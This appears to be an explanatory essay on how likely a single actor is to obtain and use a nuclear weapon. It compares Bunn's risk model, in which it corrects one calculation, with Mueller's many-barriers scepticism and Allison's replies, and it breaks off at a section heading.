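# Who could build and use a catastrophic weapon without being stopped, and what nuclear non-proliferation controls do about it

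## What a single actor would need, and where others can step in

A nuclear explosive works by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium atoms in a runaway chain reaction. Nine states own such weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), no person or group outside a government is believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. Non-proliferation controls are the treaties, inspections, export rules and physical security that governments use to try to stop the weapons from spreading further.

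For most of the nuclear age, the worry was that more governments would get nuclear weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, officials also began to fear that weapons or material would leave state control, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 increased that fear. A single actor is a person, small group or government that can act without another's consent. The question is whether such an actor could build or obtain a nuclear weapon and use it before anybody intervened. *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a National Academies study that the US Congress ordered, did not foresee an imminent attack of this kind but considered the risk significant.

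A "dirty bomb" scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The committee thought terrorists were more likely to use one than a nuclear weapon because the ingredients are easier to get, but it would kill far fewer people.

### The chain

To cause a nuclear catastrophe, a single actor must form the intention, get the material, engineer a device and use it. Other people have some chance to notice and interfere at each step, though who they are and how good their chances are vary from step to step.

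Few actors seem to intend to build or use a catastrophic weapon. NDU Press (2018), the US National Defense University's publisher, reported on a University of Maryland database of more than 517 cases since 1990 in which non-state actors sought or tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 400 involved chemical agents and 18 involved nuclear ones. The true number may be higher, since these are only the cases that came to light. Intelligence services and police are in a position to notice such an intention, as are employers and colleagues if the person works at a nuclear site. The National Academies committee worried that American intelligence agencies may lose some of their capacity for early detection as they turn from terrorism to rivalry with other great powers.

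The next link is the material, where the obstacle is physical. Every nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, together called weapons-usable material. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and less than one per cent is uranium-235, the isotope a weapon needs. The two are almost identical chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them, and an enrichment plant has to use a very slight difference in mass. Uranium counts as highly enriched once it is at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors create it inside their fuel, and somebody must then extract it from that fuel, which is dangerously radioactive.

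The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first bombs, spent most of its money on making the fissile material. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts its total spending by the end of 1945 at about $1.89 billion (some $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars). The two main production sites, Oak Ridge and Hanford, took $1.58 billion of that, or 84 per cent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took $74 million, or 4 per cent. These proportions are a better guide to what a later programme would face than the sums are, because the Americans were in a hurry and backed several production methods at once. So far, only governments have managed to make the material.

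Anyone other than a government would have to get the material from one. States hold almost all weapons, material and design expertise, so a terrorist organisation would need a state's complicity, the failure of its controls or the collapse of the state itself, according to the National Academies committee. Newcomers to the subject often confuse physical protection with safeguards. Physical protection means the guards, barriers and staff checks that keep material from thieves, and it is each state's own duty. Safeguards are the accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that governments keep nuclear material in peaceful use, but its inspectors do not guard that material.

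Experts disagree about how hard the engineering would be for someone who already had the material. The Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to the US Congress, wrote in 1977 that a small group could possibly design a crude nuclear device if it had enough material. A crude device, which official papers call an improvised nuclear device, is one made outside a state weapons programme. In 2024 the National Academies committee still held that material, not expertise, is the largest barrier. It also called construction challenging and expected a crude device to be unreliable, with an unpredictable yield and some danger of going off by accident. These judgements are compatible, but they leave open how often such an attempt would fail, which would be the most useful figure to have. Few outsiders would ordinarily have reason to see this work, so the people best placed to interrupt it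 are probably those already searching for the missing material or watching the people involved.

The last step is to use the device, which has to reach its target and go off. Border officers, police and specialist search teams may still find it on the way. Attribution, which means finding out who carried out an attack or supplied the material for it, comes too late for the victims, so its value is as a threat beforehand. The committee thought that near-certain attribution and retaliation might deter some non-state actors, but it named others who would welcome retaliation, among them the Islamic State and American "accelerationists", who hope to spark a wider war or fulfil an apocalyptic belief. A government considering supplying such people has more to lose than they do.

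### Who the actors are

A lone actor would have to complete every step with the fewest resources. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) compared lone actors and small autonomous cells with formal terrorist organisations, using two databases of unconventional-weapons cases. The lone actors' plots were cruder, smaller and less frequent. Lone actors also seemed largely to fit their ambitions to their capabilities, which would explain why so few of them aim for a nuclear explosion. These findings describe past cases and would be less reassuring if lone actors became more capable.

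A non-state group, meaning an organisation that acts without a government's authority, can divide the labour and raise money, but like a lone person it still lacks the nuclear material. Al Qaeda, the best-known case, tried to steal material and recruit scientists. The National Academies committee knew of no terrorist organisation that had acquired a nuclear weapon or a crude nuclear device.

A government can make what it needs for a nuclear weapon itself. No police force has authority over it, so only other governments might step in, using diplomacy, sanctions or, as a last resort, force. What they know depends partly on IAEA safeguards and on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons.

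An insider in a nuclear-armed state can skip most of the chain. One kind of insider is an employee or officer who helps a group get a weapon or nuclear material. The committee thought a group was highly unlikely to acquire a complete weapon but did not rule out inside help. The other kind is a leader with the authority to order a nuclear strike. In the United States only the president can lawfully order the use of nuclear weapons, a rule that the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces to a National Security Council decision of 1948. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that the rule and earlier reforms were partly meant to protect against rogue commanders, and that people who want reform now worry more about an unwise first strike. The president needs nobody else's consent and is therefore a single actor in the full sense.

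### A city or a civilisation

"Catastrophe" covers two very different scales of harm. The National Academies committee estimates that a crude device in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Bostrom counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now more than 1.2 billion people, thousands of times the toll of one crude device.

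Only a large arsenal comes near that scale directly. In the 1980s, scientists warned of a "nuclear winter", in which soot from a large nuclear exchange would block sunlight and damage ecosystems. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) examined four scenarios, from a single detonation to larger exchanges. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reported that researchers still disagree about how severe the effect on climate would be.

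A single actor could also cause harm indirectly, because one explosion, or even a false report of a threat, could set nuclear-armed states against each other. In 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and responded with a nuclear threat against Israel, though nothing came of it. If governments reacted badly enough, an actor with one bomb might cause more harm than the bomb itself would.

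### Kahn's doomsday machine

The American strategist Herman Kahn took the idea of a single catastrophic actor to its limit in *The Arms Race and Some of Its Hazards* (1960). He imagined a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy the earth if enough nuclear bombs fell on its owner's territory. Kahn used this thought experiment to attack the kind of strategic thinking that seemed to recommend such a machine. It is relevant here because it raises the question of who would build one.

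Kahn thought the United States and the Soviet Union would not build such a weapon, mainly because both were status quo powers with much to lose and no need to gamble. He also did not believe that a project costing billions of dollars could survive officials' scrutiny. In two years of briefings, he found that almost all senior officers and civilians rejected the idea, while some scientists and engineers found it appealing. This disquieted him, but he thought even they were unlikely to get such a project started as long as it stayed expensive.

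The harder case was a determined country that did not accept the status quo, was rich and competent enough to build the machine, and was desperate enough to want it. Kahn's example was a country like Germany in 1933. He wrote that many people would regard building the machine as the greatest provocation short of an attack, and that the West would probably resort to "desperate measures" rather than submit to blackmail. He therefore thought Washington and Moscow had a clear shared interest in prevention.

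So the argument depends on two obstacles, the builder's reluctance and other people's alarm. Alarm helps only if people have time to act on it. An expensive project with a long lead time gives rivals that time, but Kahn noted that many scientists expected such machines to become much cheaper.

### Why the number of actors matters

Suppose that n actors are each able to cause a catastrophe, and that each does so in a given year with probability p. The chance that one particular actor refrains is 1 − p. If the actors are independent of each other, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that at least one acts is whatever remains:

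1 − (1 − p)^n

If enough people have the means to use a catastrophic weapon, the total risk can be high even when each of them is very unlikely to use it. If nine actors each had a 0.1 per cent chance of using one in a given year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance that at least one of them would do so is about 0.9 per cent. If there were a million actors, each a thousand times less dangerous, with a one-in-a-million chance, the total would be about 63 per cent.

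Small yearly risks also add up. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) extends the formula to y years, where the chance of avoiding a catastrophe throughout is (1 − p)^(ny). A catastrophe becomes as likely as not after roughly 0.7/(np) years, which is about 77 years for the nine actors and about eight months for the million.

Sotos counts only actors with the "full stack", who can both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts their number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. A count of actors who could destroy a single city would have to include at least the other nuclear-armed states.

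The actors don't have to be malicious, either. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, apply the same formula to people who all want the common good but misjudge it independently. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them will make a large enough error to think a harmful step is worthwhile. In one of their worked cases, four agents bring the chance to about half. Their examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who saw in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war came, he confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project.

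The formula assumes that every actor is equally likely to act, which is the easiest of its assumptions to fix. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows that, when probabilities are small, an actor who is twice as dangerous as the rest can be counted as two. But using an average can be misleading when the probabilities vary widely. If one person in a million is certain to act within a year and the others never would, the average probability is one in a million. The formula then gives a yearly risk of 63 per cent, although the actual risk is 100 per cent.

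Independence is the more troublesome assumption, because actors live through the same crises, copy one another and face the same controls. If all million acted or refrained together, the chance of any attack would be one in a million, but all million would attack at once. If no two ever attacked together, the chance of an attack could reach certainty. The same p is consistent with anything in between. With nine actors at 0.1 per cent, the range is much narrower, from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. The assumption therefore matters most when there are many actors, which is also when the formula gives its most frightening results.

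The formula also treats p and n as fixed, but people work hard to change them. A threat of retaliation lowers p for a government that believes it. The collapse of a nuclear-armed state could raise both at once.

### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views about what has kept the risk low. The first credits control of the material, and holds that an actor who had it could quite possibly manage the rest, so the priority is to secure it. Sceptics reply that a group with the material would still fail at one of many steps, since it has to succeed at all of them and the probabilities multiply. A third view is that states own nearly all the material and won't hand it over because they can be deterred, so their choices matter more than what terrorists want. Bostrom argues that safety rests on the physical difficulty of making the material, and that some discovery could yet produce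 a world of "easy nukes".

All four camps can accept the chain and the arithmetic. They disagree about how much protection remains once an actor has the material, and about whether fear of retaliation deters governments that might supply it or helps at all when a government loses it. They also disagree about whether n, the number of actors who could do this at all, will stay small.

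## The view that controlling the material decides the risk

The argument for putting the material first is that no nuclear explosive works without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Graham Allison, a political scientist who then directed Harvard's Belfer Center, based a policy on this in *Ban Their Bomb*, a 2004 Financial Times article. He argued that nuclear terrorism, unlike bioterrorism, is a finite problem that governments can solve by locking up all the material. He wanted the United States and Russia to agree on a "gold standard" of security and apply it to every weapon and store of material as fast as possible. He also wanted no new national plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and no new nuclear-armed states.

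The rest of the argument is that governments know where their own weapons and material are and can guard them, whereas anything that goes missing could be anywhere. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard researcher who had advised the White House on science policy, made this argument in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). He still wanted radiation detectors at borders but expected only modest help from them. He compared a country that relied on them to a football team defending its own goal line, if that line were thousands of kilometres long.

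In October 2001, according to a 2021 HSToday article, a CIA source code-named "Dragonfire" reported that al-Qaeda had smuggled a 10-kiloton nuclear device into New York. Government scientists quietly searched the city until the CIA learned that the report was wrong. Officials could not have protected New York by guarding a particular building, because they didn't know which one to guard.

Bunn and six American and Russian co-authors reached the same priority in *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Nuclear Terrorism* (2011). The co-authors included a former intelligence chief of the US Department of Energy and a former chief of staff of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces. They judged that a crude nuclear device would not be easy to make but was potentially within reach of a technically sophisticated group. They thought terrorists were very unlikely to get a complete weapon, because weapons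 are guarded and have electronic locks, and al-Qaeda seemed to have decided that it could not enrich uranium. The remaining route is to get material that a state has already made. Because the amount needed is small and hard to detect, they put preventing its theft ahead of finding it afterwards. They could not tell whether al-Qaeda had obtained material or the expertise to use it.

The collapse of the Soviet Union offers some evidence that control at the source works. In December 1991 the US defence secretary, Dick Cheney, warned that even if the Soviets kept 99 per cent of their nuclear weapons under control, as many as 250 could still escape it. Congress then funded the Nunn-Lugar programme, which helped Russia and its neighbours secure or dismantle the weapons. Allison (2018), in *Did We Beat the Odds or Change Them?*, reported that after 25 years nobody had found a loose one. He also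 pointed to Ukraine, which gave up the last of its weapons-usable material in 2012, two years before Russia invaded Crimea and the Ukrainian government lost control of parts of the east. The programme's exact contribution is unknown because nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and a theft could have gone unnoticed.

Allison described nuclear terrorism as both inevitable and preventable, which critics called a contradiction. He meant that it was inevitable if nothing changed. The investor Warren Buffett helped him with the arithmetic. If the risk of an attack is 10 per cent a year, the chance of at least one within 50 years is 99.5 per cent. Reducing the yearly risk to 1 per cent lowers that chance to 39.5 per cent.

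These advocates are less independent of each other than they may seem. Allison and Bunn both worked at the Belfer Center, which co-produced the 2011 assessment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit co-chaired by Nunn, paid for the assessment and had already led a campaign to raise the issue during the 2004 presidential race. When the assessment came out, William Tobey, one of its authors, called complacency the main barrier to better nuclear security, according to Smith's *First Joint U.S.-Russia Assessment of Nuclear Terror Threat*. The advocates' agreement should therefore count as closer to one opinion than to four, though their shared background doesn't make the argument wrong.

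### Bunn's model

When Bunn wrote in 2006, informed observers' estimates of the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack on a major city within ten years ranged from 1 to 50 per cent. He thought a model could make the assumptions explicit and show how much a given policy might help, but could not settle which estimate was right.

The model begins with N, the number of groups that have decided to attempt nuclear violence and have some chance of succeeding. Pa is each group's probability of making a serious attempt to acquire a weapon or material in a given year. Adding up Pa for all the groups gives A, the expected number of attempts a year.

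An attempt can take one of four routes: theft by outsiders, theft with an insider's help, purchase on a black market, or a deliberate gift or sale by a state. Po, Pi, Pb and Pn are the probabilities that a group chooses each route, in that order, and they add up to 1. Pos, Pis, Pbs and Pns are the probabilities that an attempt by that route works. A group that gets this far must still turn what it has acquired into a weapon that would explode, with probability Pw. It must then decide to use the weapon, deliver it and set it off, with probability Pd. The probability that a single attempt ends in a nuclear attack is

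Ps = (Po × Pos + Pi × Pis + Pb × Pbs + Pn × Pns) × Pw × Pd

and the probability of at least one attack somewhere in the world in a year is

Pc = 1 − (1 − Ps)^A

This has the same form as the formula for many independent actors, with attempts in place of actors. Multiplying Pc by Cc, the cost of an attack, gives Rc, the yearly risk in dollars.

In the full version, every group and every attempt can have its own probabilities. For his worked example Bunn gave them all the same values. He assumed two groups, each with a 0.3 chance of making an attempt in a given year, and these figures for the routes:

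| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with an insider's help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Provision by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.20 |

He put Pw at 0.4 and Pd at 0.7. The calculation then runs as follows:

- Attempts a year: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6
- Success per attempt: 0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056
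- Chance of an attack in a year: 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034
- Chance of an attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 = 0.29

On these estimates, somebody makes a serious attempt roughly every other year, and about one attempt in 18 ends in an explosion. That gives a 3.4 per cent chance of an attack each year and 29 per cent over a decade. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, including some of the economic and political damage beyond the target city, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion a decade. If the ten-year probability were only 1 per cent, the expected loss would still be $40 billion.

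All these inputs are illustrative guesses, which Bunn called one plausible set and invited readers to replace with their own. Some look high compared with the record he described. He counted between three and six known attempts at acquisition in 15 years. If two groups were active for most of that time, each had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of making an attempt in a given year, but he used 30 per cent because other attempts might have escaped notice. With the known cases alone, the ten-year risk drops to between 11 and 21 per cent. He also knew of no confirmed attack by outsiders that was clearly meant to steal weapons or material, and no confirmed insider theft that terrorists had instigated. No known case of stolen material seemed to have come close to a sale to a real buyer.

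The most contested input is Pw, the 40 per cent chance that a group with the material could make it explode. Sceptics such as the political scientist John Mueller put the odds of completing every step far lower. If Pw were 1 per cent and all else were equal, the ten-year risk would fall from 29 per cent to under 1 per cent. Halving the chance of acquisition would still roughly halve the remaining risk, because the terms multiply. The model therefore supports guarding the material whether Pw is high or low, although guarding it reduces the risk by less when Pw is low.

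### Site security against counterterrorism

Bunn then changed the inputs to compare two policies. He supposed that better security at nuclear sites would halve the success rate of thefts by outsiders and insiders, but cut that of black-market purchases by only 40 per cent, because some stolen material might already be in circulation. He also assumed that groups facing worse odds would try less often, so he lowered Pa from 0.3 to 0.24.

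- Success in acquiring the material: 0.02 + 0.045 + 0.036 + 0.01 = 0.111
- Success per attempt: 0.111 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.031
- Attempts a year: 2 × 0.24 = 0.48
- Chance of an attack in a year: 1 − (1 − 0.031)^0.48 = 0.015
- Chance of an attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.015)^10 = 0.14

Site security therefore cuts the ten-year risk from 29 to 14 per cent. Most of this reduction comes from making attempts fail, since the risk would still fall to 17 per cent if groups kept trying as often as before.

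For stronger counterterrorism, Bunn supposed that governments would eliminate 20 per cent of the groups, leaving an average of 1.6, and reduce the remaining groups' chance of success by 40 per cent. He printed a ten-year risk of 9.4 per cent, which would make this clearly the better policy. But the calculation contains a mistake. Bunn took the 40 per cent off 0.034, the probability of an attack in a year, when he should have taken it off 0.056, the probability that an attempt succeeds. The yearly figure already allows for the number of attempts, so his calculation allows for it twice. The correct working is:

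- Attempts a year: 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48
- Success per attempt: 0.056 × 0.6 = 0.0336
- Chance of an attack in a year: 1 − (1 − 0.0336)^0.48 = 0.016
- Chance of an attack in ten years: 1 − (1 − 0.016)^10 = 0.15

So counterterrorism halves the risk, rather than cutting it to a third as Bunn thought, and the two policies are nearly equally effective. The difference of one percentage point between them is not meaningful, because the inputs are guesses. Bunn recommended doing both. If both worked as he supposed and their effects multiplied, the ten-year risk would be about 7 per cent.

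The comparison leaves out what each policy costs and how a government would know that it had worked. Success is easier to check for site security, because officials can inspect a vault but cannot reliably count the groups that might want to rob it. For example, Bunn (2021) notes in *Twenty years after 9/11, terrorists could still go nuclear* that American intelligence agencies did not mention the Islamic State in their annual threat assessment of January 2014, and by that summer it had seized much of Iraq and Syria. But counterterrorism also prevents non-nuclear attacks.

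### Why the least secure sites matter more than tonnage

In some earlier models, risk rose in proportion to the number of sites or the quantity of material. Bunn thought this unrealistic because only a few groups are trying to get the material, they make only a few attempts, and they will prefer sites where they expect to succeed. A site with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more dangerous than one with enough for ten, since material from either could cause a catastrophe. Extra guards at a site that is already secure do not make a badly protected one in another country any safer.

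The benefit of fixing the worst sites depends on how security varies around the world. When Bunn wrote, there were no binding global rules, so each country's sites tended to cluster around its own required standard, and he pictured some of these clusters at the low end. A theft is likely to succeed only where a group is capable of exploiting a site's weaknesses. If terrorists were equally capable everywhere and never improved, governments could remove most of the danger by upgrading or emptying the sites in the countries with the weakest security. This was the rationale for American help with nuclear security abroad and for proposals to remove all material from the most vulnerable sites.

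The number of sites still matters indirectly. Each additional site increases the chance that at least one is poorly secured, and each additional employee with access increases the chance that someone is corrupt. A country with fewer sites can also protect each one better for the same money.

Bunn saw reasons why modest spending might not be enough. Terrorists operate more easily in some countries than in others, so the same guards provide less safety where the threat is greater. Terrorists may also respond to better security by recruiting more people and planning more carefully, and nobody knows how capable they could become. It is fairly cheap to protect material from a few thieves or one dishonest employee, but not from a large armed team or a conspiracy of insiders. Governments also have little incentive to pay for this protection. A country sees little benefit in securing its own sites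 if it thinks the material used against it would probably come from somewhere else.

### The forecasts and the years since

Bunn noted that his 29 per cent matches the result of a well-known survey only by coincidence. For *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (2005), Senator Lugar sent questions to 132 specialists and received 85 replies. On average, they put the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years at 29.2 per cent. The median was 20 per cent, as some very high answers had pulled up the average. The two figures measure different things, because Lugar asked about an attack by anyone, including a government, although most respondents thought terrorists were the likelier attackers. Lugar stressed that this was not a scientific poll. He had chosen people whose opinions he valued, including Allison and Nunn.

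Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that most documents citing the survey ignored this warning. Answers to the ten-year question ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. About 16 per cent fell between 50 and 59, compared with about 1 per cent in each of the neighbouring ranges, which suggests that many respondents wrote 50. Some may have meant only that they didn't know. No attack had happened since the survey, and Booker and colleagues judged the experts to be poor at predicting. But in an illustrative calculation that combined the answers with the absence of attacks, the ten-year estimate fell only to 23.2 per cent.

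A clearer test is Lugar's question about how many more countries would have nuclear weapons in 20 years. The average answer was 7.5. Those 20 years have passed, and at most one more country has acquired them, North Korea, which carried out its first test in 2006. Only three of the 63 respondents had predicted fewer than two. Experts who overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by this much may well have overestimated the chance of an attack too.

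Allison's forecasts were higher still. In *How to Stop Nuclear Terror*, Allison (2004) called a terrorist nuclear attack on the United States within a decade more likely than not unless policy changed. In his book of the same year, he gave the same odds for an attack anywhere in the world. He then bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that one would happen by the end of 2014, and later wrote that he was happy to have lost. In his 2018 article, he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51 per cent or higher, but none had happened by then either.

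Allison defended his original estimate by comparing it to a coin weighted 51 to 49. One toss reveals very little about such a coin, and he thought it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to prove him wrong. He is right about one decade, but the evidence builds up faster than he suggests. Two decades without an attack have about a one-in-four chance of happening if his odds are correct, and are almost certain if the real risk is close to zero. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely in 2004 should now put the chance that Allison's odds are correct at about one in five. Bunn's inputs imply about an even chance of 20 years without an attack, so the same reasoning would put the chance that his figures are correct at one in three.

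The highest estimates have matched events much less well. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog, quoted the physicist Richard Garwin as putting the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20 per cent, though he said it could be 10 per cent. The blogger thought it was about 2 per cent. If the risk had stayed at 20 per cent a year, the chance of no explosion by the end of 2026 would have been between 1 and 2 per cent.

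The forecasts may also have been reasonable when people made them, and governments may then have reduced the risk. Allison's was explicitly conditional on governments not doing much more, and they did a good deal. After 2004, for instance, operators shut down more than 50 civilian research reactors or converted them from highly enriched uranium. HSToday credits such work, along with counterterrorism, for the absence of an attack, though its author refers to the American programmes as "we" and is not a neutral judge. A conditional forecast like Allison's is very hard to refute, because an attack would have confirmed it and the absence of one can always be credited to governments following the advice.

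By 2021 Bunn himself thought the probability appeared low. He wrote that security had improved greatly and that more than half the countries that once had weapons-usable material had given it up, although progress had slowed. He still wanted governments to do more because the consequences would be so severe. Allison likewise argued that it hardly mattered whether the odds were 51 or 15 per cent, since the precautions were cheap. He admitted that he might have slipped from analysis into advocacy.

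This is a good argument for guarding the material, but it does not show that a lack of material is why there has been no nuclear attack. Allison saw this absence as part of a larger puzzle, because terrorists had not managed any other attack on the United States on the scale of 11 September either. Guarding uranium cannot explain the absence of large non-nuclear attacks. Allison thought terrorists had plenty of motives, means and opportunities for mass killing, but that most of them lacked organisational ability.

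## The view that a group would fail at one of many steps

Sceptics think a nuclear plot requires a group to do so many different things that it would almost certainly fail at one of them, even if it obtained the material. *Nuclear Terrorism Redux* (2010) contrasts them with "conventionalists", who ask when an attack will happen rather than whether. It concludes that the margin of safety may be higher now than in the past.

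John Mueller, the best-known sceptic, points out in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that completing a series of steps can be close to impossible even if each step is possible. Experts often consider the obstacles to a terrorist bomb one at a time and find that a group could overcome each of them.

He lists 20 barriers in what he considers the most likely scenario, in which a group makes a crude nuclear device from stolen highly enriched uranium. They fall into a few broad classes. The group would struggle to find a genuine seller, because there seems to be hardly any market, and many of the people who claim to be buying or selling are police officers or swindlers. It would also depend on the loyalty of criminals, who could demand more money or turn the group in for a reward, and of skilled recruits, who would have to stay committed for months or years. Relatives, neighbours or colleagues might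 become suspicious and inform the police. The work could also go wrong, and the group would have no chance to test the result.

Mueller contrasts this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. That plot was small, needed few technical skills and did not rely on criminals or strangers. Its organisers could choose people for loyalty alone, whereas a nuclear plot needs many people who are both loyal and highly skilled. The hijackers had to keep control for only a few hours, and even so one of the four planes failed to reach its target.

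### The arithmetic

Mueller calls his calculation tentative, perhaps only illustrative, and invites readers who distrust such numbers to skip it. He first gives the group a 50 per cent chance of passing each of 20 barriers, which he regards as absurdly generous. If the barriers are independent, the chance of passing all of them is one half to the 20th power, or one in 1,048,576. He thinks a one in three chance at each barrier is somewhat more realistic, which makes the overall chance one in 3,486,784,401.

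Those odds are for a single attempt. Mueller also calculates the odds for 100 attempts, although he thinks a dozen would be more plausible. The chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is about one in 10,000 if a group has an even chance of getting past each barrier, and one in 35 million if its chance at each is one in three.

The result is extremely sensitive to the chance at each step:

| Chance of passing each step | Chance of passing 10 steps | Chance of passing 20 steps |
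|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 60 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 35 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 11 per cent | 1.2 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1.05 million |
| 33.3 per cent | 1 in 59,049 | 1 in 3.5 billion |

Bunn's illustrative inputs gave each attempt a 5.6 per cent chance of ending in an attack. Spread evenly over 20 steps, that is about an 87 per cent chance of success at each step. Mueller's more generous estimate used 50 per cent, and that difference alone makes Bunn's overall figure nearly 60,000 times higher. Nobody has the evidence to measure the difficulty of such steps precisely enough to choose between 87 and 50 per cent.

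### Whether the steps are independent

Multiplying the chances is valid if each one is the chance that a group passes a step after passing every earlier one. Treating the steps as independent also assumes that a group's success at the earlier steps is no guide to how it will do at the later ones. Mueller says he tried to choose barriers that were independent or nearly so. Recruiting scientists, for example, is a different job from equipping a workshop for them.

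But a group that has passed ten barriers is probably more capable than most. Suppose that one group in ten has a 95 per cent chance of passing each step and the others have a 45 per cent chance. The average is still one half, as in Mueller's generous case. But the capable groups would pass all 20 steps 36 per cent of the time, so a group picked at random would have about a one in 28 chance of success, rather than one in a million. If the capable groups had only an 80 per cent chance at each step, the chance for a random group would be about one in 870. The overall risk therefore depends almost entirely on how good the best groups are, which is hard to judge from an average.

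Mueller concedes that there are some "synergies" between the barriers, but argues that they hardly matter, because even a thousandfold improvement would only raise the odds from one in 3.5 billion to one in 3.5 million. In the example above, though, variation between groups improves the odds more than 30,000-fold. His conclusion therefore also depends on no group being nearly as capable as the best ones in the example, which is a question about the record of actual groups.

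Several barriers may also depend on someone noticing the theft. Mueller assumes that police around the world would be searching for the stolen material and that governments would be offering large rewards for it, which would make it harder to keep accomplices loyal, stay hidden and cross borders. If nobody noticed the theft, all these steps would become easier at once. Mueller recognises this and considers a reliable inventory of nuclear material almost as important as guarding it.

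Dependence between steps can also make a plot less likely to succeed. A group that picks recruits for loyalty is less likely to be betrayed, but may end up with worse engineers. Success at one step then makes failure at another more likely, so multiplying the average chances of passing each step overstates the chance of passing them all.

In Mueller's figures, a group also gets only one try at each barrier. With two independent tries, each with an even chance of success, the chance of passing a barrier rises to 75 per cent, and the chance of passing all 20 rises from one in a million to about one in 315. A group can try again after some failures, such as a deal that falls through, but other failures end in arrest or death. Mueller adds that every failed plot exposes weaknesses that governments can fix, so later attempts should be harder.

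The number of steps is also partly a matter of choice. Mueller says he could have made a longer list, because some of his entries combine several tasks. If he had split each barrier in two and kept the chance at one half, the same plot would have had about a one in a trillion chance of success. If he had merged the barriers into ten, it would have had a one in 1,024 chance. To keep the result the same, an analyst who splits a step with a 50 per cent chance into two equal parts has to give each part about 71 per cent. Mueller argues that one half is already generous for entries that combine several tasks.

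His numbers therefore cannot establish odds of one in a million, let alone one in billions. His argument that a long plot can fail in many ways is stronger. A forecaster who considers only whether each step is possible will overestimate the danger.

### The reply from Harvard

Allison (2009), of Harvard's Belfer Center, replied in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* that Mueller "misunderstands probabilistic risk assessment", the method of estimating a risk by putting a probability on each step that leads to it. He objects first that a group would have to complete some of the steps before it tried to get the material, so the chance that a group making the attempt has passed those steps is 100 per cent. He also thinks some steps are unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country.

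The first objection is right about the odds for an attempt already under way. But the preparatory steps still reduce the risk, because groups that fail at them never make an attempt. Shortening the list also wouldn't bring Mueller's figure near Allison's. If five of the barriers were removed and a group had a one-half chance of passing each of the others, its chance of success would be about one in 33,000. The two men mainly disagree about how hard the remaining steps are, and Allison cites bomb designers who considered the engineering far easier than Mueller does.

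Allison's objection about missing material is more damaging. He says that in 18 documented cases of trafficking in highly enriched uranium or plutonium, nobody had reported the seized material missing. If that is typical, the worldwide search that Mueller expects might never begin. But the authorities did recover material in these cases, which shows that traffickers can fail even when nobody has noticed a theft.

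Allison also argues, as he would again in 2018, that the exact likelihood hardly matters because the consequences would be so terrible. That is reasonable if the likelihood is 1 per cent, since Bunn's $4 trillion cost still implies a large expected loss. But Mueller's estimates are far lower. At one in a million the expected loss is $4 million, and at one in 3.5 billion it is little more than $1,000. Allison's argument therefore works only if Mueller's estimates are far too low.

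Mueller thinks even a catastrophic risk is acceptable if it is small enough, just as drivers accept the possibility that a wheel will come off at speed. He still supports securing nuclear material, a measure he considers fairly cheap, and developing forensic methods to trace the material's origin. He objects to the sense of urgency and to expensive or violent policies. He argues that wars and sanctions meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have contributed to more deaths than all nuclear explosions. His main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Allison also condemned the invasion but denied that fear of nuclear weapons played a significant part in the decision.

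### Levi's layered defence

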